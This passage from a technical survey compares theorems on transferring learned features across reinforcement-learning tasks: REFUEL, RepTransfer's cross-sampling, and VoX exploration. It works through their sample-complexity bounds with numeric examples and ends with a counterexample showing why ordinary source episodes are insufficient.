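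The experimental results suggest the opposite. In one experiment, the learner chose among images of handwritten digits, and each task assigned its own rewards to the ten digits. Features from ten source tasks led to lower regret on new tasks than features from five. In a 4-by-4 maze, a learner using features from a single source task did not converge on new mazes, as one would expect if one head cannot span the heads of the new tasks. The experiments used a gradient-based approximation because the algorithm in the theorem requires an exact search over a set of functions.

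The dependence condition does not require a distribution $q$ to be given, but it can be just as demanding. If the class is rich enough that its prediction on one image can change without affecting the others, an image depends only on its own earlier appearances. The source data must then contain many copies of every image that appears in the target task.

Lu, Yue and colleagues prove the transfer theorem only for contextual bandits, in which the learner's actions do not affect what it sees next. They expect no essential obstacle to extending it to Markov decision processes and leave that to future work. But the coverage condition would be harder to meet, because it would have to hold for every state the target learner reaches, and those states depend on the target's own transitions.

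## Source tasks explored online: every observation must be reachable

Without a simulator, the agent has to explore before it knows the features. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues proved one of the first transfer theorems with online access to both the source tasks and the target task. Their algorithm, REFUEL, explores all $K$ source tasks together without rewards and produces one feature map $\hat\phi$ and a model of each task.

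### Exploring all source tasks at once

REFUEL repeats the following round until its models are accurate enough.

1. For every source task and every step $h$, the agent plays an episode. It follows that task's current exploration policy to the state at step $h-1$, takes two random actions, and records the transition from step $h$ to step $h+1$.
2. It fits one feature map and $K$ heads to all the transitions so far, by maximising the total of $\log\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_k(s')\rangle$ over all tasks.
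3. In each task it computes a bonus $b_k(s,a)$ from the learned features, as LSVI-UCB does, and caps it at a constant.
4. It chooses the next $K$ exploration policies together, to maximise

$$\sum_h\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^K\big(\mathbb E_{\pi_k}[b_{k}(s_h,a_h)]\big)^2},$$

where the expectations come from the fitted models.

Fitting the $K$ models jointly lowers the average error bound per task. After $n$ rounds, their squared errors add up to at most about $2(\log|\Phi|+K\log|\Upsilon|)/n$, so the feature class adds only $2\log|\Phi|/(Kn)$ to the average. If $\log|\Phi|=10{,}000$, $\log|\Upsilon|=100$ and $K=100$, the average bound is about $400/n$, compared with $20{,}200/n$ for a task fitted alone.

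However, the agent doesn't know how the total error divides among the tasks, so it cannot compute an error bar for any one of them. Suppose the error in task $k$ is at most $a_kx_k$, where $x_k$ is a measure of uncertainty that the agent can compute and $a_k$ depends on the task's unknown share. The agent does have a limit on $\sum_k a_k^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_k a_kx_k\le\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

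This is where the square root in step 4 comes from. The agent explores wherever its bound on the combined error is largest.

The square root also makes planning harder. An agent can maximise an ordinary sum of rewards by working backwards one step at a time, but with the square root, the best policy for one task depends on the policies for the others. Cheng and colleagues assume a subroutine that solves this planning problem. Agarwal, Song and colleagues, who explore each source task separately, point out that the problem may be computationally hard.

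When REFUEL stops, the error of its models, averaged over the source tasks, is at most $\varepsilon$ under every choice of policies. This guarantee assumes only realizability and low rank. It doesn't require coverage, because a state that no policy can reach adds nothing to the error. But the bound is on the average, so the error in a single task can be as large as $K\varepsilon$.

### What the bound says about sharing

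The number of episodes that REFUEL needs in each source task is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{H^3d^4A+H^5dA^2+H^5d^3A}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac1K\cdot\frac{H^3d^2A^2+H^5A^3/d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Cheng and colleagues compare this with the single-task bound for REP-UCB, $H^5d^4A^2/\varepsilon^2$. REFUEL's bound is lower once $K$ is of order $A/d^5$, and they conclude that learning the tasks jointly is provably more efficient than learning them one by one. *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still summarises the result this way, provided there are enough tasks.

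That condition usually holds automatically. With $d=A=10$, the threshold is one ten-thousandth of a task. With the one-hot features of a block process, $d$ is at least $A$, so the threshold never exceeds one. The threshold exceeds one task only when $A$ is larger than $d^5$. With 1,000 actions and three features, for example, it is about four tasks. In most problems, then, REFUEL's bound is already better than REP-UCB's with a single source task, when there is nothing to share across tasks.

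The table compares the bounds for the small problem used earlier, with $d=A=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. RAFFLE, a single-task algorithm developed after REFUEL, comes from *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*.

| Result | Source tasks | Episodes per task, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| REP-UCB | 1 | $10^{13}$ |
| REFUEL | 1 | $1.22\times10^{11}$ |
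| REFUEL | 100 | $1.20\times10^{11}$ |
| RAFFLE | 1 | $1.1\times10^{10}$ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | 1 | $10^5$ |

Going from one task to 100 lowers REFUEL's bound by less than 2%. Most of the bound comes from the bonus in step 3, which is reliable only if the agent has estimated the covariance of the learned features accurately. The agent chooses $\hat\phi$ after seeing the data, so the estimate has to be accurate for every candidate in $\Phi$. This requirement introduces a factor of $\log|\Phi|$ in each task, which the joint fit does not reduce.

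RAFFLE's bound is $H^3d^2A(d^2+A)/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, REFUEL can improve on it only if $d$ is larger than $H^2$ and $A$ is larger than $d^2$, however many source tasks there are. Proving that sharing saves data would require a lower bound for single tasks that exceeds an upper bound for joint learning. The RAFFLE paper's lower bound is $HdA/\varepsilon^2$, which is always below REFUEL's upper bound of $H^3d^4A/\varepsilon^2$. Sharing may well still save data. Agarwal and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues proved a multi-task bound in 2023 in which the term for the feature class does not grow with the number of tasks, though their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

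### From the source models to the target

To show that $\hat\phi$ works on a new task, Cheng and colleagues add three assumptions.

- **Fixed combination.** At every state and action, the target's transition probabilities are within $\xi$ of $\sum_kc_kP_k(s'\mid s,a)$, where $P_k$ are the transition probabilities of source task $k$ and the coefficients $c_k$ lie between 0 and $C_L$.
- **Observational reachability.** In each source task some policy visits every raw state with a probability density of at least $\kappa$.
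- **Pointwise error from average error.** For any two models in the class, the difference at any state and action is at most $C_R$ times the average difference over all states and actions.

Let $e_k(s,a)$ be the error of the learned model of source task $k$, let $\pi_k$ be the policy from the reachability assumption, followed by a random action, and let $v$ be the density of the uniform distribution over states. Then

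$$\max_{s,a}e_k(s,a)\;\le\;C_R\,\mathbb E_{\text{uniform}}[e_k]\;\le\;\frac{C_Rv}{\kappa}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_k}[e_k].$$

The pointwise assumption gives the left inequality. Reachability gives the right one, because $\pi_k$ visits each state at least $\kappa/v$ times as often as uniform sampling would. The agent never has to find $\pi_k$, since REFUEL's guarantee holds for every policy. By that guarantee, the averages under $\pi_k$ add up to at most $K\varepsilon$ over the source tasks. Combining the learned heads with the coefficients $c_k$ then gives a model of the target that is linear in $\hat\phi$ and has an error at every state and action of at most

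$$\zeta=\xi+\frac{C_LC_RKv\,\varepsilon}{\kappa}.$$

The fixed combination is a strong form of the linear span condition. Probabilities sum to one, so if $\xi=0$ the coefficients must too. The target is then a mixture, as if each step followed the rules of a source task drawn at random with the coefficients as probabilities. No coefficient can be large, so the magnification seen in regression does not arise, and the source heads don't have to span all $d$ dimensions. If two hidden states behave identically in every source task, they also do so in the mixture, so a learner can merge them without loss. This holds even if their rewards differ, because the agent knows the target's reward function and does not have to express it in terms of $\hat\phi$.

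But mixtures leave out simple cases. Suppose a robot sees red walls in one source task and blue walls in the other, and the target building is red in the west wing and blue in the east. A mixture would put both colours in both wings. Agarwal and colleagues cover this case by letting the coefficients vary with the next state. *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure* (2024) describes their measure of task relatedness as capturing the existing settings for representational transfer.

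This proof needs reachability because a mixture of the source tasks can lead the agent to places it never saw in some of them. Suppose the first action leads to the kitchen in source task 1 and to the hall in source task 2. In the target, the agent will sometimes arrive in the kitchen and then move by the rules of task 2, but its data from task 2 contain no kitchens. The problem does not arise if the tasks differ only in their rewards. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also begins with reward-free exploration, but all its tasks have the same dynamics, so data from one task are valid for the others.

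Having many possible images does not by itself make the reachability constant bad here, because the bound depends only on the ratio $v/\kappa$, which is 1 if some policy visits all images equally often. Timing is more of a problem, because the proof uses reachability at every step and the episodes start in one fixed state. Every state must therefore be reachable after a single action, unless each step has its own set of states.

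### Small average errors and neural networks

The pointwise assumption is the hardest of the three to defend. It becomes useless when a candidate can be wrong in one tiny region, as does the condition that Lu and colleagues place on $q$. Cheng and colleagues suggest neural networks for the fitting step, and even a small network can have such an error. If the state is a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 1, about 300 rectified linear units can compute a function $g$ that equals 1 at the centre of a cube with side 0.5 and 0 everywhere outside it. Suppose one model's features are always $(1,0)$, another's are $(1-g(s),\,g(s))$, and both have the same two heads, which lead to different next states. The models disagree completely at the centre of the cube, but the cube fills less than one part in $10^{30}$ of the space. $C_R$ is therefore at least $10^{30}$ for any class that contains both models.

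A trained network may be much smoother than the worst member of its class, and the proof compares only the fitted model with the true one. But the theorem assumes nothing about training that would guarantee smoothness. Realizability requires the class to contain the true model, which is more likely for a larger class, but enlarging the class can raise $C_R$ and never lowers it. Agarwal and colleagues expect $C_R$ to grow with the number of states in typical problems. Since $\varepsilon$ must be inversely proportional to $C_R$, the number of source episodes grows with the square of $C_R$.

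### The target bounds

Online, the agent runs a version of LSVI-UCB on $\hat\phi$. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, its policies over $T$ episodes fall short of the best one, on average, by a quantity of order

$$Hd\,\zeta+\frac{H\sqrt d\,\max(d,\sqrt p)}{\sqrt T},$$

where $p$ measures the complexity of the class of reward functions. The term with $\zeta$ comes from imperfect features, and no amount of target data removes it. The other term is the cost of learning the head. If the reward is linear in about $d$ features, it is $Hd^{1.5}/\sqrt T$, the same as for LSVI-UCB with known features. It does not depend on the number of actions.

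Offline, the agent has only $N$ episodes that some other policy recorded. It subtracts its uncertainty from the estimated values instead of adding it, and so avoids actions for which it has little evidence. If the recorded data cover the learned features with a smallest eigenvalue of $\psi$, the loss is of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt\psi}\left(H\sqrt d\,\zeta+\frac{H\max(d,\sqrt p)}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

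The agent can check this coverage condition itself, because it concerns $\hat\phi$, which it knows.

In the small problem with $p=d$, the loss from learning the head falls to 0.1 after about $10^7$ target episodes, as it does with known features. To keep the loss from imperfect features at 0.1 as well, $\zeta$ must be at most 0.001. With five source tasks and the best possible constants ($\xi=0$ and $C_L=C_R=v/\kappa=1$), $\varepsilon$ must be 0.0002, and REFUEL's bound is about $3\times10^{16}$ episodes per source task. The five source tasks together then need as many episodes as learning 15,000 target tasks from scratch with REP-UCB. These are upper bounds, and the actual numbers may be far lower, but taken at face value the theorem justifies pre-training only for a very long series of target tasks.

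The number of episodes needed per source task also rises with the number of source tasks, $K$. The target could be identical to the source task with the least accurate model, whose error may be $K\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ has to shrink like $1/K$ and the episodes per task grow like $K^2$. A target that mixes all the source tasks equally avoids this, because $C_L$ is then $1/K$ and cancels the factor $K$ in $\zeta$.

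### Doing without the pointwise assumption

Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar theorem for online access that drops the pointwise assumption and allows coefficients that vary with the next state. They assume that any policy that covers the true features also visits every raw state and action with probability at least $m$. A target policy visits any state and action with probability at most 1, so the average error under any target policy is at most $1/m$ times the average error on the source data. The learned features are then accurate on average under every target policy, though perhaps not at every state. Agarwal and colleagues show that this average accuracy is enough for LSVI-UCB.

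Since $m$ shrinks as the number of possible images grows, the amount of source data needed still depends on that number. Agarwal and colleagues include the theorem mainly to show the limits of their proof that online access can fail when the source data cover only the features.

Cheng and colleagues report no experiments, but Agarwal and colleagues tested online pre-training on a combination lock, an environment where the agent must find the right actions over 25 steps. They used five source tasks and generated observations the same way in each, so every observation was reachable in every task. With the pre-trained features, the agent solved the target in about 8,000 episodes, compared with 7,000 for an agent that had the true features. BRIEE, an algorithm that learns the features on the target itself, needed 181,000 episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 148,000 over five runs.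 The agent could not solve the target with features from any single source task. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the learner merging hidden states that behave identically in that task.

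## Covering only the true features: transfer with simulators for the source tasks

Cheng and colleagues proved transfer with online access, assuming that the agent can reach every observation in every source task. The main theorem of Agarwal and colleagues (2022, final version 2023) assumes only that in each source task some policy covers the true features $\phi$, but it requires a simulator for every source task. The agent learns the target task from ordinary episodes, whereas Lu and colleagues also needed a simulator for the target task.

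### Span coefficients that vary with the next state

All tasks share $\phi$, and the learner's classes contain $\phi$ and the heads of the source tasks. Where Cheng and colleagues combine the source tasks with fixed weights, Agarwal and colleagues let the weights change with the next state. At every step and for every next state $s'$,

$$\mu_{\text{target}}(s')=\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_k(s')\,\mu_k(s'),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_{\text{target}}(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_k(s')\,P_k(s'\mid s,a).$$

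If $s'$ can follow $(s,a)$ in the target, it must therefore be able to follow the same $(s,a)$ in at least one source task. The coefficients may be negative and may differ from step to step. Two numbers measure their size:

$$\alpha_{\max}=\max_{h,k,s'}|\alpha_{k,h}(s')|,\qquad \bar\alpha=\max_h\sum_{k=1}^K\max_{s'}|\alpha_{k,h}(s')| .$$

The bound on source data depends on $\alpha_{\max}$, and the bound on target regret depends on $\bar\alpha$.

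In a mixture of source tasks the weights are the same for every next state and add up to one, so $\bar\alpha=1$. The more general condition also covers buildings that share a floor plan but differ in wall colour and lighting. Let $o_k(s'\mid z')$ be the probability that the robot sees the image $s'$ when it stands at position $z'$ in building $k$. Each image shows exactly one position, and the robot moves between positions in the same way in every building, so the condition reduces to

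$$o_{\text{target}}(s'\mid z')=\sum_k\alpha_k(s')\,o_k(s'\mid z').$$

It is enough that the image can occur in one source building. The earlier target has a red west wing and a blue east wing. If the first source building is red and the second is blue, then $\alpha_1(s')=1$ for red images of the west wing, $\alpha_2(s')=1$ for blue images of the east wing, and the other coefficients are zero. Here $\alpha_{\max}=1$ and $\bar\alpha=2$.

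Since $\bar\alpha$ adds up each source task's largest coefficient, it can be large even if the coefficients for any single next state are small. If there are 100 source buildings, each in its own colour, and each of the target's 100 rooms has a different one of these colours, $\bar\alpha$ is 100. If every room of the target showed all 100 colours equally often, all coefficients could be $1/100$ and $\bar\alpha$ would be 1. The regret bound is 100 times larger in the first case, although it is hard to see why learning should be that much harder.

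### Cross-sampling

The algorithm, RepTransfer, has four steps.

1. In each source task $i$, the agent explores without rewards until it has a policy $\pi_i$ that covers the features.
2. For every ordered pair of source tasks $(i,j)$ and every step $h$, it collects $n$ transitions by cross-sampling. It follows $\pi_i$ in task $i$ to a state and action $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ at step $h-1$. It resets the simulator of task $j$ to $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ and draws the next state $s$. Then it picks a random action $a$, resets the simulator of task $i$ to $(s,a)$, and records the state $s'$ that follows.
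3. It fits one feature map and $K$ heads to all these transitions, by maximising the sum of $\log\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_i(s')\rangle$ over all pairs $(i,j)$.
4. It freezes $\hat\phi$ and runs LSVI-UCB on the target task.

In symbols, the sampling rule is

$$(\tilde s,\tilde a)\sim\pi_i\text{ in task }i,\qquad s\sim P_{j,h-1}(\cdot\mid\tilde s,\tilde a),\qquad a\sim\text{uniform},\qquad s'\sim P_{i,h}(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

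Agarwal and colleagues write in their explanation of the algorithm that the last transition comes from "task $k$", which suggests a third task. Their published formula and proof both use task $i$ again, so the agent needs $K^2$ datasets per step instead of $K^3$.

In the kitchen and hall example from the previous section, the agent lacked data on leaving the kitchen under the rules of task 2. Cross-sampling with $i=2$ and $j=1$ supplies these data through a detour via task 1. The agent starts in task 2, the simulator of task 1 takes it to the kitchen, and the simulator of task 2 produces the next state.

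Cross-sampling also makes the learner represent images from different tasks consistently. In the example with the coloured buildings, the data for the red building include transitions that start from blue images. That building's head must therefore predict the same next states from a red and a blue image of the same position, so the learner can no longer number the positions differently on red and blue images. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such inconsistent numbering can occur under the same assumptions without simulators.

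This is a demanding requirement for the simulators. The red building never shows blue walls, yet its simulator has to accept a blue image and return the red image that would come next. Agarwal and colleagues consider generative access realistic where a high-quality simulation is available. But a typical simulator stores the robot's position and computes the image from it. To cross-sample, an engineer would copy the position from one simulator to the other, which requires knowing which positions correspond. This is easy if the source tasks are variants of one simulator with different textures or physical constants. If they are separate programs, the engineer has to supply much of what the agent is supposed to learn.

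### Finding policies that cover the features

The first of the proof's three parts shows that the agent can find the policies $\pi_i$. In each source task, the agent runs a two-phase subroutine called Exploratory Policy Search.

The first phase fits a model with a reward-free version of REP-UCB, which plans for the exploration bonus alone. From the rounds in the second half of training, the agent keeps the model from the one in which the planned policy collected the smallest total bonus. After about $H^6d^4A^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the prediction error of this model is at most $\varepsilon$ under every policy. In the small problem with $d=A=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $10^{15}$ episodes, compared with $10^{48}$ for FLAMBE.

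The second phase uses no real data. The agent runs LSVI-UCB inside the fitted model for $N$ simulated episodes with all rewards set to zero, so only the bonus guides it. Each episode uses a different policy, and $\pi_i$ is a random choice among these $N$ policies.

The second phase covers the learned features $\hat\phi$, but the rest of the proof needs coverage of the true features $\phi$. Suppose the mixture of policies failed to cover some direction of $\phi$. By assumption, some policy visits every direction, so the uncertainty in $\phi$ under that policy would be large. The fitted model is itself low-rank, so the proof can bound that uncertainty by the uncertainty in $\hat\phi$ one step earlier. After enough simulated episodes, the uncertainty in $\hat\phi$ is small under every policy, so the mixture must have covered the direction.

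If $\psi$ is the coverage constant of the best policy, this argument guarantees that $\pi_i$ covers the features with a constant $\lambda$ of order

$$\lambda\approx\frac{\psi^2}{A^3d^5H^7}.$$

The guarantee does not keep improving with more simulated episodes, because it has the form $a/\sqrt N-b/N$, which is largest at a finite $N$, of order $A^3d^6H^8/\psi^2$. The proof also requires the fitted model's error to be at most $1/N$, so the first phase takes $A^3d^4H^6N^2$ episodes, or about $A^9d^{16}H^{22}/\psi^4$ at that $N$.

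The guaranteed $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\psi$. The $d$ eigenvalues in the coverage condition add up to at most 1, so with $d=10$ the largest possible $\psi$ is 0.1. Even then, with $A=H=10$, the guaranteed $\lambda$ is only $10^{-17}$. The policy the agent finds may cover the features much better than this, but the later bounds use the guaranteed value.

### Accuracy in a task the agent has not seen

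The second part of the proof shows that the target is nearly linear in $\hat\phi$. Let $e_k(s,a)$ be the error of the learned model of source task $k$ at a state and action. The maximum-likelihood fit guarantees that the squared errors, averaged within each of the $K^2$ datasets and added up over all of them, come to at most

$$\zeta\approx\frac{\log|\Phi|+K\log|\Upsilon|}{n}.$$

The proof constructs a target head for the learned features by combining the learned source heads with the span coefficients, $\tilde\mu(s')=\sum_k\alpha_k(s')\hat\mu_k(s')$. The agent cannot compute this head because it does not know the coefficients, but it fits its own weights on the target and needs only that a good head exists. At any state and action, the error of $\hat\phi$ with $\tilde\mu$ is at most $\alpha_{\max}\sum_ke_k(s,a)$.

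It remains to bound the average of $e_k$ when the agent follows some policy $\pi$ in the target. The proof goes back one step, as in the argument for low-rank processes in the first section. Since $\pi_k$ covers all directions of $\phi$ in task $k$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e_k(s_h,a_h)]\le\sqrt{\frac A\lambda\;\mathbb E_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)\sim\pi_k\text{ in task }k}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim P_{\text{target}}(\cdot\mid\tilde s,\tilde a),\;a\sim\text{uniform}}\big[e_k(s,a)^2\big]} .$$

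The factor $A$ pays for replacing the action of $\pi$ with a random one. On the right-hand side, the agent explores task $k$ until step $h-1$ and then makes one move by the rules of the target. It has no data from the target, but by the span condition $P_{\text{target}}$ is at most $\alpha_{\max}\sum_jP_j$. A move by the target's rules is therefore at most $\alpha_{\max}$ times the sum of the corresponding moves in the source simulators, and these are exactly the moves that cross-sampling makes. Adding up over $k$ gives an average error of at most

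$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{A\,\alpha_{\max}^3\,K\,\zeta}{\lambda}}$$

under every policy in the target. At the first step of an episode there is no earlier move, and the proof relies on all tasks starting from the same distribution of states.

The coverage condition in this proof involves only the true $\phi$, because $\hat\phi$ enters only through the errors $e_k$, which the cross-sampled data control directly.

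The same error bound would hold with less exploration. All source tasks share $\phi$, so the policy that covers the features could come from any of them. The agent could always start in task 1, take one step in task $j$, and record the next transition in task $k$. Because the first task is fixed, this scheme would still need only $K^2$ datasets, and only task 1 would need a covering policy.

### Regret when errors are small only on average

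LSVI-UCB's original guarantee for imperfect features requires the error to be small at every state and action, but the bound above only limits the average error. Cheng and colleagues used their pointwise assumption to meet this requirement. The third part of the proof doesn't need that assumption.

The standard analysis relies on optimism, which means that the estimated value of every state is at least its true optimal value. When errors are small only on average, optimism can fail at some states. The new analysis instead proves that the estimates are nearly optimistic on average along the path of the best policy. LSVI-UCB caps its estimates at $H$, and a capped estimate is always at least the optimal value because no policy can collect more than $H$ in total reward. At all other states, the error of the one-step prediction is at most the bonus plus about $H\varepsilon$ on average. The proof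 therefore follows each path only until it first meets a capped estimate. Over a whole episode, the estimated value at the start is at most about $H^2\varepsilon$ below the optimal value.

The regret is then roughly the size of the bonus multiplier $\beta$ times the total uncertainty the agent meets, which is of order $H\sqrt{dT}$. The multiplier has to allow for noise in the target data, which takes about $\bar\alpha dH$, and for errors in the features, which take about $H\sqrt{dT}\,\varepsilon$. Multiplying out gives

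$$\text{Regret}(T)\;\lesssim\;\bar\alpha H^2d^{1.5}\sqrt T+dH^2T\varepsilon .$$

The second term has the same form as the one Jin and colleagues found for errors that are small everywhere.

The factor $\bar\alpha$ in the first term comes from the combined head $\tilde\mu$, which doesn't have to give valid probabilities together with $\hat\phi$. Some values may be negative, and their absolute values may add up to as much as $\bar\alpha$ instead of 1, so the bonus must be larger. To set it, the agent has to know an upper bound on $\bar\alpha$, but not the individual coefficients.

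### The final bounds

If the agent collects enough source data to make $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$, the regret in the target is of order $\bar\alpha H^2d^{1.5}\sqrt T$. With $\bar\alpha=1$ this is the bound for LSVI-UCB with the true features. The number of simulator calls per source task is of order

$$\frac{A^4\alpha_{\max}^3d^5H^7K^2T}{\psi^2}\big(\log|\Phi|+K\log|\Upsilon|\big).$$

This figure is for a single step $h$ of the episode. The agent draws separate data for each step, which multiplies the total by $H$. The figure also excludes the episodes the agent uses to find the policies $\pi_i$.

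The table gives the values of the bounds for $d=A=H=10$, five source tasks, $T=10^7$ target episodes, $\psi=0.1$ and $\alpha_{\max}=\bar\alpha=1$. These values omit constants, logarithms and the factor that depends on $\Phi$ and $\Upsilon$.

| Cost | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration, episodes per source task | $A^9d^{16}H^{22}/\psi^4$ | $10^{51}$ |
| Cross-sampling, simulator calls per source task and step | $A^4\alpha_{\max}^3d^5H^7K^2T/\psi^2$ | $2.5\times10^{26}$ |
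| Cross-sampling if each $\pi_i$ covers the features with constant $\psi$ | $A\alpha_{\max}^3K^2T/\psi$ | $2.5\times10^{10}$ |
| Total regret in the target | $\bar\alpha H^2d^{1.5}\sqrt T$ | $10^7$ |

The regret amounts to a loss of 1 per episode, out of a possible total reward of 10. The bound on exploration is 25 orders of magnitude larger than the bound on cross-sampling, so counting only simulator calls greatly understates what the theorem requires. The weak guarantee for the exploratory policies also accounts for nearly all of the cross-sampling bound. Since the transfer argument works with any covering policies, good policies from elsewhere reduce the cross-sampling bound by a factor of $10^{16}$. The five source tasks then need about $10^{11}$ simulator calls per step, fewer than the $10^{13}$ episodes in REP-UCB's bound for learning one target task from scratch.

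As with REFUEL, the bound per source task grows with the square of the number of source tasks, $K$. One factor of $K$ comes from combining each task with $K$ simulators, and the other from adding up the errors of $K$ models in the proof. The bounds are worst cases, and in the combination-lock experiments an agent with features from cross-sampled data learned the target almost as fast as one with the true features.

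### The cost of a rare observation

Suppose there is one source building, and the target building has the same positions and rules of movement. Whenever the robot stands in a certain corridor, it sees an image of the corridor with the lights off with probability 0.01 in the source and 0.5 in the target, so that image's coefficient is $0.5/0.01=50$. The other images of the corridor have a total probability of 0.99 in the source and 0.5 in the target, so their coefficients are about 0.5. Both $\alpha_{\max}$ and $\bar\alpha$ are therefore 50, whereas they would be 1 if the lights were off equally often in both buildings.

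The bound on target regret grows 50-fold, and the bound on simulator calls grows by a factor of $50^3=125{,}000$. In the example from the table, the regret bound becomes 50 per episode, which is meaningless when an episode offers a total reward of at most 10. To bring the bound back to 1, the agent needs 2,500 times as many target episodes. The number of simulator calls is proportional to $T$, so it grows by another factor of 2,500.

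Some loss of this kind is natural, because the agent has seen the dark corridor in only one of every hundred visits to the corridor. Agarwal and colleagues argue that some dependence on the size of the coefficients seems unavoidable in the worst case, but they have no matching lower bound. The cube of $\alpha_{\max}$, however, comes partly from their choice of $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$. The main term of the regret already contains the factor $\bar\alpha$, so the error term can be larger without dominating it. With $\varepsilon=\bar\alpha\sqrt{d/T}$ the two terms are equal, and the number of simulator calls grows with $\alpha_{\max}^3/\bar\alpha^2$ instead of $\alpha_{\max}^3$. For the dark corridor, this reduces the number of calls by a factor of 50 and at most doubles the regret bound.

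Better source tasks help far more than a better $\varepsilon$. If a second source building has the lights off half the time, the dark image has a coefficient of 1 on that building, and the other images of the corridor keep their coefficient of about 0.5 on the first. If the second building also supplies the images of all other positions with coefficients of 1, $\alpha_{\max}$ falls from 50 to 1 and $\bar\alpha$ from 50 to about 1.5.

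### Exploration without a reachability assumption

Feature coverage rules out any source task with an unreachable hidden state, even if that state doesn't matter. Later work has removed this restriction for a single task. The first version of *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs*, from 2023, assumed that for some $\eta>0$ the agent can reach every state $s$ with probability at least $\eta\|\mu(s)\|$. A revision dropped the assumption but needed more samples. In the current version of the algorithm, VoX, still without the assumption, the number of episodes needed grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

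VoX produces a small set of policies called a policy cover. For every state that some policy can reach with probability at least $\varepsilon\|\mu(s)\|$, the cover contains a policy that reaches it with at least a fixed fraction of the highest achievable probability. Leaving out the other states does little harm within a single task, because no policy could collect much reward there.

The probability of reaching a state $s$ at the next step is $\langle\mathbb E_\pi[\phi],\mu(s)\rangle$, so a policy affects it only through its average feature vector, which has $d$ entries. To find the cover, VoX looks for $d$ policies whose average vectors form a barycentric spanner, meaning that any other policy's vector is a combination of these $d$ vectors with coefficients between $-C$ and $C$. The highest probability of reaching $s$ is then at most $C$ times the sum of the $d$ policies' probabilities,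 so at least one of them reaches $s$ with at least $1/(dC)$ of that highest probability. With $d=10$ and $C=2$, this fraction is a twentieth, or a fortieth after allowing for errors in the spanner. At each step of the episode, from first to last, VoX learns $\hat\phi$ from data that the earlier policies collected, finds the $d$ policies by planning, and adds a random action to reach the next states.

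Removing the reachability assumption required a modest change to the planning step. The planner now receives a reward only where the learned features point in the desired direction, and zero elsewhere, so rewards are never negative, as the new proof requires.

VoX needs about $d^{13}A^2H^6(d+\log|\Phi|)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. It could replace the exploration step in RepTransfer, because feature coverage with constant $\psi$ means the agent can reach every state $s$ with probability at least $\psi\|\mu(s)\|$. If $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $\psi$, VoX's policy cover includes every state, and choosing at random among the cover's policies covers the features. This would lower the exploration bound in the table's example from $10^{51}$ to about $10^{24}$ episodes per source task.

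This makes exploration easier, but transfer still needs the coverage condition, because a state that is negligible in a source task can be common in the target. For example, a robot might walk along a beam. In the source task, it slips with probability one half at each step, spends one step falling, and then stays on the ground. In the target, it never slips. The span condition holds with coefficients of 2 for being on the beam, 0 for falling and 1 for being on the ground, so $\alpha_{\max}=\bar\alpha=2$. After 30 steps, the robot is still on the beam in every target episode but in only about one source episode in a billion. VoX would leave out the far end of the beam for any practical $\varepsilon$. The constant $\psi$ is at most one in a billion, so the bounds for RepTransfer are useless here too.

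With a simulator, the agent can avoid this problem by resetting to the last state on the beam whenever the robot slips and trying again. This takes it through all 30 steps in about 60 calls. RepTransfer instead explores in ordinary episodes and resets its simulators only for the last two transitions of each sample. An algorithm that explored by resetting would need a rule for choosing which states to return to, since it cannot know in advance which ones will matter in the target.

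## A counterexample: source tasks that never show the same observations

RepTransfer needs simulators that accept images from other tasks. Ordinary episodes are much easier to collect, but Agarwal and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that they are not enough. This holds even when all source and target tasks are block processes with exactly the same hidden dynamics, some policy covers the features in each source task, and the target satisfies the linear span condition.

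The agent may play any number of source episodes before it outputs a feature map $\hat\phi$. For any pre-training algorithm, there are tasks of this kind on which, with probability at least one half, every policy of the form

$$\pi(s)=f\big(\{\hat\phi(s,a)\}_{a},\{r(s,a)\}_{a}\big)$$

earns at least 0.5 less than the best policy. In the proof the best policy earns 1, so the agent loses half of the achievable reward. The function $f$ can be anything, even a function chosen with full knowledge of the target. The only restriction is that it treats two images alike if they have the same learned features and rewards. LSVI-UCB with frozen features produces policies of this form.

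### Two positions and two colours

The smallest example has two steps. The agent starts at position 1 or position 2 with equal probability and goes left or right. From position 1, left leads to room 3 and right to room 4. From position 2, left leads to room 4 and right to room 3. In the target task, room 3 gives a reward of 1 and room 4 gives nothing. The source tasks have no rewards.

The agent sees only images. In the first source task, everything is red, and the four places look like R1, R2, R3 and R4. In the second source task, everything is blue, and the same places look like B1, B2, B3 and B4. In the target task, each place looks red half the time and blue half the time.

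The agent can learn from its source episodes where each action leads, but two labellings of the positions explain these data equally well.

| Image | After left | After right | True position | Swapped labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | R3 | R4 | 1 | 1 |
| R2 | R4 | R3 | 2 | 2 |
| B1 | B3 | B4 | 1 | 2 |
| B2 | B4 | B3 | 2 | 1 |

The swapped labelling also assigns B3 to room 4 and B4 to room 3. With these labels the blue task has the same rules as the red one, since going left from "position 2" still leads to "room 4". No algorithm can tell the two labellings apart, however many source episodes it sees. If a coin toss decides which one is true, any algorithm picks the wrong one with probability one half.

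Suppose the agent picks the swapped labelling when the other is true. R1 and B2 then have the same features, so the agent goes left with the same probability $p$ on both. But it should go left on R1 and right on B2, so it reaches room 3 with probability $p$ from R1 and $1-p$ from B2, which averages to one half. The same happens with R2 and B1, so every policy earns 0.5.

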